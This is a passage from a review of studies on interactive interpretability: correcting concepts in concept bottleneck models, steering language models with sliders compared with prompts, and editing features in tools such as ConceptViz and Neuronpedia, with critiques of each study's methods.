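The subjects of these conversations suggest what the error might be. The prompts for unempathetic replies had told the model to focus only on facts, so the vector may partly measure how factual a conversation is. If so, kind, practical advice could easily get a low score. Empathy scores were negative in P229's conversation about politics and retirement savings. In P146's conversation, the score dropped from slightly positive to −0.65 after a question about a retirement account, a change that the fixed display didn't show. P224 had also asked for practical advice.

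P146's case also shows why the score shouldn't be dismissed. P146, who could see only the outdated fixed display, called the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. That is much the same conclusion as the hidden score, which averaged −0.51 over the nine turns after the drop. The researchers chose their examples from people with high and low errors, so these cases can't show how often people's ratings agree with the scores. For P224, though, the text is better evidence than the score, and the low score needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a correction.

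Editing could help provide one. Neither of the two trait displays lets users change a score, so both studies test only inspection. With a slider, P224 could have raised the empathy value and asked the same question about audiobooks again. If the new reply gave the same advice more warmly, that would be some evidence that the score measures empathy. If it dropped the advice and offered sympathy instead, P224 would have had good reason to keep trusting the text.

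## Does correcting a model's concepts improve decisions?

Correcting a model's concepts can greatly improve its answers when every correction is right. But nobody has yet shown that real users who can correct the concepts make better decisions than those who can only see them. Most of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, on tasks with right answers, such as telling two species of sparrow apart.

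### How a correction changes the answer

The first step of a concept bottleneck model, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of concept values c. The second step, f, turns those values into an answer y:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

When a user changes some of the values, the list becomes c′, and the model runs only its second step again:

y′ = f(c′)

Since f never receives the photograph, nothing else in the image can override the correction.

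Suppose a model has to decide whether a bird is a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow, and uses a single concept, "striped chest", with 1 for present and 0 for absent. It multiplies this value by a weight of 2, adds a bias of −0.5, and converts the resulting score into a probability:

P(Savannah) = 1 / (1 + e^−score), where score = 2c − 0.5

If the model misses the stripes, c is 0, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so it predicts "Le Conte's". A user who can see the stripes changes c to 1. This raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, so the prediction becomes "Savannah".

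When the model uses more concepts, correcting one of them may not fix a wrong answer. Suppose the model has also wrongly detected a warm-coloured chest and plain sides, which together lower the score by 3 points. Correcting the stripes now raises the probability only from 0.03 to 0.18, and the answer is still "Le Conte's". The user has to correct the other concepts too, or reject the answer.

### Corrections that are always right

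The early evidence for correcting concepts came from simulations in which Koh and colleagues had a program replace the model's concept values with the recorded ones. On knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts, such as all those about wing colour.

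Koh's team calls the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concepts. The team also says only careful studies with people could show whether a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone. A real radiologist has to notice a mistake, know the right value, take the trouble to change it and decide whether to believe the new answer. Four years later, in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) still described it as a common assumption that people supply correct values whenever the concept is visible.

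Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show how much depends on this assumption. They generated pictures of two fictional types of robot, distinguished by body parts such as the shape of the head, and trained a concept bottleneck model to tell them apart. They then compared a perfect corrector with a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time:

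| Concepts corrected per robot | Accuracy, corrector always right | Accuracy, corrector right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| No limit | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The procedure starts with the concept most likely to change the answer, so the first correction produces most of the improvement. After that, the imperfect expert increasingly replaces right values with wrong ones. Asking users to check every concept could therefore produce worse answers than asking them to check only one.

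It also matters which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A language model and the simulated expert were both right about 80% of the time overall, but the language model recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. The language model was guessing whether the robots had knees, which was the concept that most often needed correcting.

Some models become less accurate even when every correction is right. Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so Skirzyński and colleagues also had another AI model label the robots' concepts for training. Correcting every concept then lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The model had learned to use information in the exact concept values, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, and a correction to 0 or 1 removes that information. Corrections also can't supply a concept that the model lacks. When the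 concept list left out some foot shapes, the model was right about only 77% of the robots with those feet after every correction, compared with 92% of the others.

### What people changed in Blackjack and dermatology

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottleneck models with people. In the larger of two studies, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. They played the first game alone and the other 14 with a model that used the cards to suggest whether to take another card, stop or surrender. The model's concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card.

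The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 13. The model was right about 99% of the time for half the groups and about 81% of the time for the other half. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw the concepts, and one could change the concepts with sliders. The fourth had sliders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

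Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them. They made 243 edits, of which 29 changed the suggested move. The researchers classified 83 edits as corrections and 160 as adjustments, which covered both uncertainty and experimenting. They counted an edit as a correction if the person changed that concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1, whether or not the concept had been wrong. Someone who needed two tries to fix a real mistake would therefore have counted as adjusting.

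Furby's team tested whether the edits made the concepts more accurate by measuring precision (the share of concepts marked as present that were present) and recall (the share of concepts present that were marked). With the weaker Blackjack model, edits improved both measures or left them level. With the stronger one, precision fell, and recall dropped before recovering as people made more edits. This may be because people were trying out changes to values that were already right.

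More accurate concepts did not usually lead to more accurate suggestions, and only the weaker model's suggestions improved after edits. Furby and colleagues think people were changing concepts that the model gives little weight, which would also explain why so few edits changed the suggested move.

Seeing the concepts slightly improved people's own moves. With the stronger model, people who saw fixed concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Across both models, the difference was just significant on a one-sided test (p = .042). Editing the concepts brought no significant gain. The most encouraging result came from the group with the weaker model and sliders but no saliency maps, where people who edited chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those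 who didn't. But this group had only 13 people, and they decided for themselves whether to edit.

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust, and report that editing increased it. People agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they made an edit, and on 77.1% of other moves. However, the researchers counted agreement with any suggestion the model gave before or after the edits. If an edit changed the suggestion from taking a card to stopping, either choice counted as agreement. A fairer comparison uses only the 60 moves with edits, where people agreed with the model's first suggestion on 46 and its last on 50. Even that small rise could mean that people edited the concepts until the suggestion matched their own choice.

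In the smaller study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and chose between melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All the participants could edit its concepts, and seven did. Those seven diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, and the other five 78.0%.

Participants agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 81.8% of the photographs where they made no edits, and on 65.6% of those where they did. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing kept the doctors' trust close to the model's real accuracy of 70%. It is at least as likely that disagreement led to the editing, since a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to open the sliders and look for the mistake.

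The study of doctors had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped them. It also had no groups that saw only the diagnosis or only fixed concepts. In Blackjack, the only unaided result is people's 74.4% score in their first game, so the effect of the model's help on any later improvement can't be separated from the effect of practice.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

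Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise these gaps in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* and report two much larger experiments that include the missing groups. After exclusions, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged whether birds were Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows.

Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support. Some had no help, some saw only the model's answer, and the rest saw the answer below six boxes, one for each concept. A box was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. Half of these people could click a box to switch its concept on or off, which updated the answer, while the other half couldn't change the boxes. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten. Participants got no feedback, but the five most accurate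 people in each group won £5.

The two tasks deliberately differ in how familiar the subject is and how clear the concepts are. Most people have some experience of suspicious emails, but concepts such as "operational tone" are vague. Few people can identify sparrows, but a striped chest is easy to look for. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows and 74% of those for emails.

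| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts clearly beat the unaided group. The direct comparisons between the supported groups were not significant in either experiment, so the results don't show that concepts are better than the answer alone. Anyone who copied the model would have scored 80%, only two or three points below the groups with concepts.

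Most of the improvement on the sparrow task came from people accepting the model's correct answers. When the model was right, unaided people were right 74% of the time, people who saw only its answer 85%, and people who saw concepts about 90%. When the model was wrong, no group did clearly better than another. On the email task, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right on about 68% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = .047). This is the experiments' only clear evidence from randomly assigned groups that concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes.

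The sparrow experiment excluded 196 people for failing an attention check, of whom 130 had no support and only 9 had editable concepts. Bogani and colleagues suggest that unaided participants weren't used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden in it. If the people who remained in that group were unusually careful, the experiment understates the benefit of support. The researchers also stopped assigning people entirely at random after the first 400, to fill the groups, but report that the results were the same for those 400 alone.

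### How well people corrected the model

People who could edit the model's concepts changed the wrong ones more often than the correct ones. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. The difference was smaller for emails, at 22% and 9%, which is consistent with the email concepts being vague.

But 31 of the 87 people who could edit the email concepts never did, and neither did 30 of the 86 who could edit the sparrow concepts. The others corrected only about half of the mistakes on sparrows and about a third of those on emails. Steinmann and colleagues propose software that could help. It stores inputs that the model got wrong, warns the user when a new input looks similar, and can reapply an earlier correction instead of discarding it after one use. They too tested it with simulated corrections, so we don't yet know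 whether real users would respond to the warnings.

Bogani and colleagues report in their paper's supplement that when they gave the sparrow model the recorded value of every concept, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly, up from about 81%. The test was easy because the dataset gives all birds of a species the same concept values. Still, a simulation like Koh and colleagues' would have predicted nearly perfect results, but people with the same controls reached 83% accuracy.

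For emails, the recorded values raised the model's accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%, so even perfect corrections would have left most of its mistakes in place. This is probably because six concepts leave out much of what makes an email fraudulent. Bogani and colleagues had also removed some useful clues, such as the sender's address, so that people would rely on the concepts. They attribute the lack of benefit from editing concepts for emails to vague concepts and to people's confidence in a familiar task. Both may have contributed, but the small gain possible from perfect corrections seems a simpler explanation.

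### Does the ability to edit add anything?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models, and particularly their interactive part, can improve decisions. However, the ability to edit concepts made almost no difference in the fairest test of the interactive part, which compares fixed and editable concepts. Both groups saw the same information, but only one could edit the concepts. Both scored 83% on emails, and on sparrows the group with fixed concepts scored 82% and the group with editable concepts scored 83%.

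The case for editing depends on a second analysis that excludes people who could edit concepts but never did. Excluding them raises accuracy with editable sparrow concepts from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = .049) but not significantly higher than the 82% for people who saw fixed concepts (p = .71).

This analysis removes the least active third of one group but keeps everybody in the others. People who try the boxes may also look harder at the birds, and would have scored well without the boxes. Leaving out 30 people raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, so those 30 must have scored about 77%. They saw the same screen as people with fixed concepts and never used the extra control, so typical participants in their position should have scored about 82%. Thirty people are too few to be sure, but the gap suggests that they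 were less careful or less able from the start.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the result, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it. Leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment did not produce a comparable improvement.

Their supplement weakens this reply. It compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with the odds for unaided people. Leaving out the non-users raised the ratio from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows. These increases, about 24% and 36%, differ less than the reply implies. People were also no more accurate on emails where they made an edit (82%) than on emails where they didn't (83%). If dropping non-users improves the results even where editing doesn't help, self-selection is the obvious explanation.

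Comparing individual sparrows gives better evidence for editing. People correctly identified 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. The analysis accounted for differences in people's skill and in how hard each bird was to identify, so neither is likely to explain the whole difference. But someone who happens to look closely at a photograph is more likely both to spot a wrong concept and to identify the bird, even if changing the concept doesn't help.

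An experiment could separate the effect of examining the concepts closely from the effect of seeing the model's updated answer. Everyone would mark the concepts they think are wrong, but only half would see how the model's answer changes. Both groups would have to look equally closely, so if the people who saw the new answers made better decisions, the improvement would have to come from the model's response to their corrections.

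Letting people edit a model's concepts may also make them less likely to reject a right answer because some concepts are wrong, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't capture. When the model classified a sparrow correctly, people who couldn't edit the concepts seemed more likely to reject its answer when more of the displayed concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = .042), but neither trend was clear by itself, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

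Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the supported groups in either experiment. After the researchers left out the non-users, people with editable concepts rated one of the eight statements lower than people with the answer alone did. That statement was that the system does the task better than a novice would. People who have just found several of a model's mistakes may have good reason to think less of it.

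### Editing where a model looks

An earlier study, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), found much the same with a different kind of edit. It used a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of known examples. Users select which squares of a 49-square grid over the photograph the model should consider. This changes which evidence the model uses, but doesn't correct any named concept.

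Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning, mostly postgraduate students, had to accept or reject the model's original answer. It was right half the time, so guessing would have scored 50%. Over 1,400 decisions, participants were right 72.68% of the time with fixed explanations and 73.57% when they could choose the squares. They used the control, seeing about two new answers per photograph on average, but it didn't help them catch mistakes. They rejected wrong answers 60.13% of the time with fixed explanations and 59.39% with editable ones.

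What happened after an edit seems to have influenced people's decisions:

| Model's original answer | After the user chose new squares | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.43% |

People appear to have treated an unchanged answer as confirmation. This helped when the model was right, but when it was wrong and didn't change its answer, they did little better than a coin toss. The edits may not have caused all of these differences, because the photographs on which the answer changed may have been harder or easier than the others.

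Nguyen and colleagues offer two reasons why the control made so little difference overall. Most of the birds were large and central in the photograph, so the model was already using the right part of the image. The classifier also had weaknesses that often made the control ineffective.

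## Do steering sliders give people better control than prompts?

A restaurant suggestion or a draft email has no single right answer, so the practical test of a control for generated text and pictures is whether it works better for people than typing a request. In the studies so far, sliders have saved effort, and in one small experiment they helped people match a specified target slightly more often. They have not reliably made people feel more in control.

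### More sliders, more work

An early study, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), tested sliders on pictures but did not compare them with prompts. In it, 138 online participants tried to turn a computer-generated face into a target face. Each slider moved the image generator's internal representation along one of the main directions in which its faces vary. These directions had no names, and one direction could affect several features at once, such as hairstyle and skin tone.

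Each participant worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19%. With more sliders, participants also finished further from the target and reported more effort and frustration. Part of this difficulty comes from the task, because the target differed from the starting face on every slider, so participants with ten sliders had to get ten settings right. Someone editing a picture for their own purposes could leave most of the sliders unchanged.

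Participants did every task twice, once with plain sliders and once with sliders that had a strip of five preview images. With plain sliders, they tended to try each one in turn and at first moved away from the target. The previews led them more directly to a useful slider and reduced the number of actions, but did not make them detectably faster or more accurate. Looking at previews takes time, and the images took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update. The previews also did not always make a slider's meaning clear. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels.

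Users may need more than a label to understand a slider for an abstract concept. The physical sliders in *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* have names such as "vibrancy", and the developers added a table of adjectives to explain them. They are also building a version with ready-made personality profiles, because adjusting abstract traits separately can be demanding.

### Steering towards a stated preference

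*Steerable Chatbots* avoided the problem of many sliders by steering one labelled concept at a time. The researchers had GPT-4o write replies for people with opposite tastes, such as budget and luxury, and trained a probe on a model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of reply. They used the probe's weights as the concept vector.

Fourteen people used Gemma-2-9B to choose a gift, plan a holiday, find a restaurant and pick recipes. Each task had its own concept, such as cost for gifts and touristy or "hipster" places for holidays, and participants first rated their own taste on each from 1 to 10. They used a different interface for each task:

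- With the prompt-only chatbot, they could only type.
- With the slider, they could set the steering strength themselves and change it at any time.
- With calibration, they first compared pairs of replies written at different strengths. After each choice the software moved the strengths closer to the preferred one, and after two or three rounds it fixed the setting for the conversation.
- With the learning chatbot, the software inferred the strength from their messages. A complaint that the gifts were too expensive would move it towards "budget", and the screen showed the new setting.

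The researchers measured the taste a reply expressed by comparing its text with Yelp reviews, such as those of cheap and expensive businesses. The table shows how closely this measure followed people's stated tastes and the steering strength.

| Interface | Correlation with stated taste | Correlation with steering strength | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.11 | – | 0 people |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 people |
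| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 people |
| Learning | 0.26 | 0.40 | 5 people |

All three steered chatbots matched people's tastes better than the prompt-only one. The calibration chatbot's replies matched best, but they were almost unrelated to the steering strength, so steering is unlikely to explain that match. One participant's calibration ended far towards "budget" by mistake, and the participant then kept asking for luxury options. Typed corrections like these may have helped, but people could also type corrections to the prompt-only chatbot, whose replies matched worst. With so few people, much of the difference between interfaces may be chance. The reported p-values also appear to treat each reply as independent evidence, although replies in the same conversation have a lot in common.

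People did not rate any steered chatbot significantly higher than the prompt-only one for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using it again, but they expected all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better.

The researchers treated the interface each person was most likely to use again as that person's favourite, and nobody's favourite was the prompt-only chatbot. If people had picked among the four interfaces at random, the chance of this would have been only about 2%, so the preference for steering was probably real. The researchers also report that people were more satisfied with their favourite than with prompting. That comparison is less convincing, because taking each person's best result from three steered chatbots would favour steering even if all four interfaces were equally good.

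People's reasons for their choices varied widely. Those who preferred the slider wanted to decide for themselves, and one described using it for one preference and typing the rest. Others liked the learning chatbot because they could just talk, though one participant felt judged by its guesses. Another compared calibration to an eye test, where repeated choices between A and B lead to the right prescription. The slider's numbers also caused trouble because a participant and the chatbot may interpret the same luxury setting differently.

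The researchers acknowledge that their baseline was weak. The prompt-only chatbot had no information about its users, and its interface did not help them describe their preferences.

### Finding sliders in a model's own drafts

Someone had to decide in advance that cost would matter to people buying gifts. DimSteer, the writing tool by Mallavarapu and Gu, instead creates new sliders for each prompt based on how the model's own drafts differ.

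The language model, Qwen3.5-4B, first writes 30 drafts from the same prompt. The software records the activations at one layer and averages them over each draft, so each draft becomes one point in activation space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. If three drafts had average activations of (1, 3), (2, 3) and (6, 3), the first direction would be (1, 0), because only the first number varies.

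DimSteer keeps at most three directions. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and suggests a label, such as "Formality". It also identifies which end is more formal, because the analysis that finds the direction doesn't determine this. DimSteer then removes sliders with near-duplicate labels and shows the rest beside the draft. Moving a slider steers the model along its direction. Writers can also type the name of a missing concept, and DimSteer builds a vector for it from contrasting examples.

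Drafts may not vary in the ways a writer wants to change them. In an earlier test by Mallavarapu and Gu, eight people asked for 245 style changes across 20 prompts. About 73% of the top two directions matched something people had asked for, but these directions covered only 44% of the kinds of change they requested.

In the main study, 16 people revised five drafts by typing instructions and the same five with DimSteer's sliders. Four of the tasks were the same for everyone, including a description of a thunderstorm and an urgent message to colleagues, and the fifth was each participant's own. Both interfaces used the same model and could highlight what had changed in a draft. The researchers told people using DimSteer to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts typed instructions.

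| Outcome | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Perceived success (median, 1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control | 7 people | 9 people |
| Preferred overall | 5 people | 11 people |
| Would rather use for own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

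The reduction in effort is large, and all 16 participants reported lower mental demand with the sliders. But the results are unusually uniform, with times ranging only from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders and from 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with typing, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the study. The differences in control and overall preference could easily be due to chance. People who preferred typing liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both methods together.

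Participants may have saved some of that effort by attempting less. A writer who sees sliders for urgency, formality and directness may adjust those and stop, whereas a writer with an empty text box has to think about what else is wrong. Participants decided for themselves when a draft was good enough, and no independent reader compared the finished drafts. That comparison matters because the sliders can make very strong edits, with an added vector one and a half times as long as the activations at either end of a slider.

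In DimSteer's most distinctive result, all 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to request those changes in a prompt. The second finding is hard to take at face value, because the sliders for the workplace messages included "Formality" and "Enthusiasm", which are fairly obvious things to ask for. One participant already wanted "more seriousness" and recognised formality as a better name for it. A better example is the participant who wanted the thunderstorm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't describe how, and liked the "Dissonance" slider.

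A writing tool may not need activations to suggest useful sliders. In a small follow-up, eight other people judged sets of slider labels without knowing whether they came from DimSteer or a commercial chatbot. They rated 81% of DimSteer's labels as useful, compared with 84% of the chatbot's. DimSteer's labels were more often both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%), which is some evidence for its approach. However, people saw only the labels, so the comparison doesn't show which sliders would have worked better.

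### Sliders made from prompts

Sliders can also control a model without editing its activations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, describe a system that turns phrases in a prompt into sliders, menus and switches. If a writer asks for a funny blog post, for example, "funny" can become a slider. The software calculates how likely each possible next word is with the phrase in the prompt and without it, and then exaggerates or reduces the difference:

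new score = score without + λ × (score with − score without)

The scores are log probabilities, and the slider sets λ from 0 to 3. At 0 the phrase has no effect, and at 1 it has the same effect as in an ordinary prompt. If a word scores −6 without "funny" and −5 with it, setting λ to 2 gives the word a score of −4.

Zhang and colleagues' user study is the best test of control over text because it gave people specific targets. Twelve participants tried to reproduce three versions of a text with the controls and three with ordinary prompts. A rater who didn't know which interface had produced each text checked it against four criteria, such as the right tone and audience, and a second rater reviewed the scores. Texts made with the controls met 3.61 criteria on average, compared with 3.31 for prompts (p = .036), or about one more criterion for every three texts. Participants also rated the interface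 with controls as more controllable and transparent.

The advantage is small, and the test probably favored the controls because the targets differed in the same qualities the system was designed to adjust. Sliders made up only about half of the controls people created, so the advantage can't be due to sliders alone.

In a separate test without users, a language model rated how strongly each text showed the requested qualities. On a seven-point scale, each step up on the slider raised the rating by 0.61 points on average, while writing the same number into the prompt raised it by 0.32. An ideal slider would raise it by 1. *Persona Dosing* (2026) addresses a similar problem for activation edits by calibrating the steering strength so that, on average, the output shows the requested trait level.

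People may like a slider even when its scale is unreliable. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) tested a five-step slider for the complexity of scientific answers. GPT-5 mini wrote all five versions from one prompt, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the flexibility, but ten wanted more distinct levels. The researchers then tested several language models on 98 scientific questions. The best model increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of the questions.

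### Painting concepts onto a picture

All these sliders change a whole reply or picture. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) presents Paint With Ember, an app in which people select a concept, such as a horse, and paint it onto a canvas where they want it to appear. The software then edits the image generator's activations in that area.

The generator, SDXL-Turbo, represents a picture as a 16 × 16 grid of squares at the layer that Goodfire edits. A sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features describes the activations in each square. Hundreds of features may be active across one picture, and many are too narrow to paint with. For instance, Goodfire found no single feature for a cat's whole head, but did find features for details such as the eyes and the fur around the face.

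The app therefore groups features into larger concepts using non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts with a table F that lists the strength of every feature in each of the 256 squares, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

F ≈ WH

W gives the strength of each group in each square, and H gives the mix of features in each group. Neither table contains negative numbers, so groups cannot cancel each other out. With three groups, one example picture separates into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field.

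Painting a concept sets its strength in W for the chosen squares, and dragging it moves those values elsewhere. Users can also change the mix of features in H, as in a demonstration that turns a sailboat into a ship with large sails. The grouping seems to matter, since Goodfire got a cat's head when it painted with the full "cat head" group but not when it used only the group's strongest feature.

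Goodfire did not publish a user study. In a footnote, it reports that people in "user testing" enjoyed the app more when the text prompt controlled only the style, because other prompts could conflict with the painted concepts in confusing ways. The footnote doesn't include the number of people, their tasks or any measurements. Painting could have an advantage over prompting, since the position and shape of an object are hard to describe in words. A researcher could test this by giving people a target picture, as Dang and colleagues did, and comparing how closely they match it by painting and by typing.

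### Stronger models and harder tasks

The three studies that compared sliders with prompts for writing or choosing used models with four to nine billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so researchers can't run the same test on closed commercial models. A stronger model would probably follow typed instructions more accurately, and prompting already does better than steering on benchmarks. But even a model that followed instructions perfectly wouldn't help a writer who doesn't know what to ask for.

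Sliders may be more useful to other people than they were to the participants in these studies. All 12 of Zhang and colleagues' participants used language models for writing every day, as did 13 of the 16 who tried DimSteer. People with little experience of prompting might benefit more from seeing the options, but might also find it harder to notice when a slider does something unexpected.

None of these studies directly measured whether people could predict what a slider would do. When Mallavarapu and Gu asked whether the text had changed as expected, the median answer was 5 out of 7. People were less sure that the sliders changed only what their labels described, with a median of 4.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants used the view that highlights changes, but trial and error was slow because a new draft took about 15 seconds to appear.

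A more direct test would show people a slider's label and two new drafts, and ask which draft came from moving the slider up. The researchers could repeat the test with a different prompt, because a slider labelled "Formality" may behave differently in a story and in an email. They could also ask people what else had changed between the drafts. Side effects matter more in factual writing than in drafts about gifts and thunderstorms, because a slider that makes a medical leaflet simpler might also remove a warning.

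## What do specialists learn by editing features?

A specialist who edits a feature usually wants to know why the model gave a certain answer, and getting a better answer is only a clue. By editing a feature, specialists can learn whether it contributed to a particular output, and in one small study they used editing to correct two simple failures. The studies of these tools have not tested whether editing gives specialists a more accurate mental model than inspection alone.

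### Search, inspect, edit, compare

Most specialist tools let the user search for features related to a concept, inspect the texts on which a promising feature is active, edit the feature and compare the outputs. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) supports all four steps for Gemma-2-2B. It covers 16,384 features in each of the model's 26 layers, or more than 400,000 in total.

In one demonstration, an expert searched for "plant", and the software showed which layers had the most features with labels closely matching the query. After adding cultivation and agriculture to the query, the expert chose the fourth layer and found a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics".

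The software then ranked sample texts by how strongly they activated the feature and, separately, by how close they were in meaning to its label. With a good label, the two rankings should roughly agree. One text activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature seemed to respond mainly to the word itself.

Finally, the expert steered Gemma while it continued a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. When the expert raised the feature, the text focused on plants, and when the expert suppressed it, the text shifted to the surroundings and the visitor's emotions. This is some evidence that the feature affects how much Gemma writes about plants. It doesn't show whether the feature represents the word or the botanical meaning, because in a garden both lead to the same text. A sentence about a car factory would be a better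 test. If raising the feature made Gemma mention flowers there, the botanical meaning would be more likely.

Searching by label can't find a feature whose label is wrong, and automatic labels are often wrong. Users can instead start from a text and list the features it activates. When the expert selected names such as Superman and Batman, ConceptViz found a feature that also responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules. It apparently represented characters from entertainment franchises, while a neighbouring feature covered heroes more generally.

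### Neuronpedia and its circuit diagrams

Neuronpedia, the public website whose feature labels ConceptViz uses, supports the same cycle for many more models. By late 2026 these ranged from GPT-2 Small to recent open models such as Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Users can search more than 50 million features and vectors by the meaning of a label or by running text through a model. Each feature has a page that shows the examples that activate it most strongly, the words it makes more likely and how often it is active. The page also has a box for testing new text.

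On the steering page, users choose the strength of an edit and can also set the random seed, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. Using the same seed with and without an edit removes one source of random differences between the replies. The site has also expanded beyond sparse autoencoders. In 2026 it added natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and in November Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models.

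A feature's page shows what the feature does in general, but a specialist may want to know how several features combined to produce one answer. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, June 2025) introduced diagrams, developed with Anthropic, that help with this. For a given prompt, a diagram shows the active features as nodes and links them according to how much each seems to influence the others and the next word. Users group related features, such as several about Texas, and form a hypothesis about the steps the model took.

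Two months later, Neuronpedia began letting users test such a hypothesis by editing nodes in the diagram. Lin (2025) demonstrated this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The hypothesis was that the model infers Texas from Dallas, combines Texas with the idea of a capital, and arrives at Austin.

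| Edit | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

These results are more informative than a single changed answer because each edit produced a specific mistake that fits the hypothesis. Without "Texas", the model still named a state capital, but it was New York's. If the edit had only damaged the model, there would be no reason to expect it to name a capital. Lin says the edits don't prove the hypothesis but calls them "pretty strong evidence".

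The California edit is weaker evidence than the other two. Lin advises users to look for such features in the model's later layers, which are close to the output. A late California feature might directly make "Sacramento" more likely, even if the model never computed which state Dallas is in. Suppressing "Texas" could also directly lower the score of "Austin", because the two words are closely associated. Repeating the edits with other cities, and with questions about Texas that don't involve its capital, would help rule out these explanations.

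Neuronpedia extended the diagrams to Gemma 3 in January 2026. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced diagrams that include attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. With more complete diagrams, specialists can form more hypotheses, but they still need separate edits to test each one.

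### Why a model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.8

Specialists can also start from a mistake and search for its cause. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* presents a tool called Monitor and its use on a well-known error in which language models often ranked 9.8 below 9.11. Transluce, the research lab Steinhardt co-founded, released Monitor in 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

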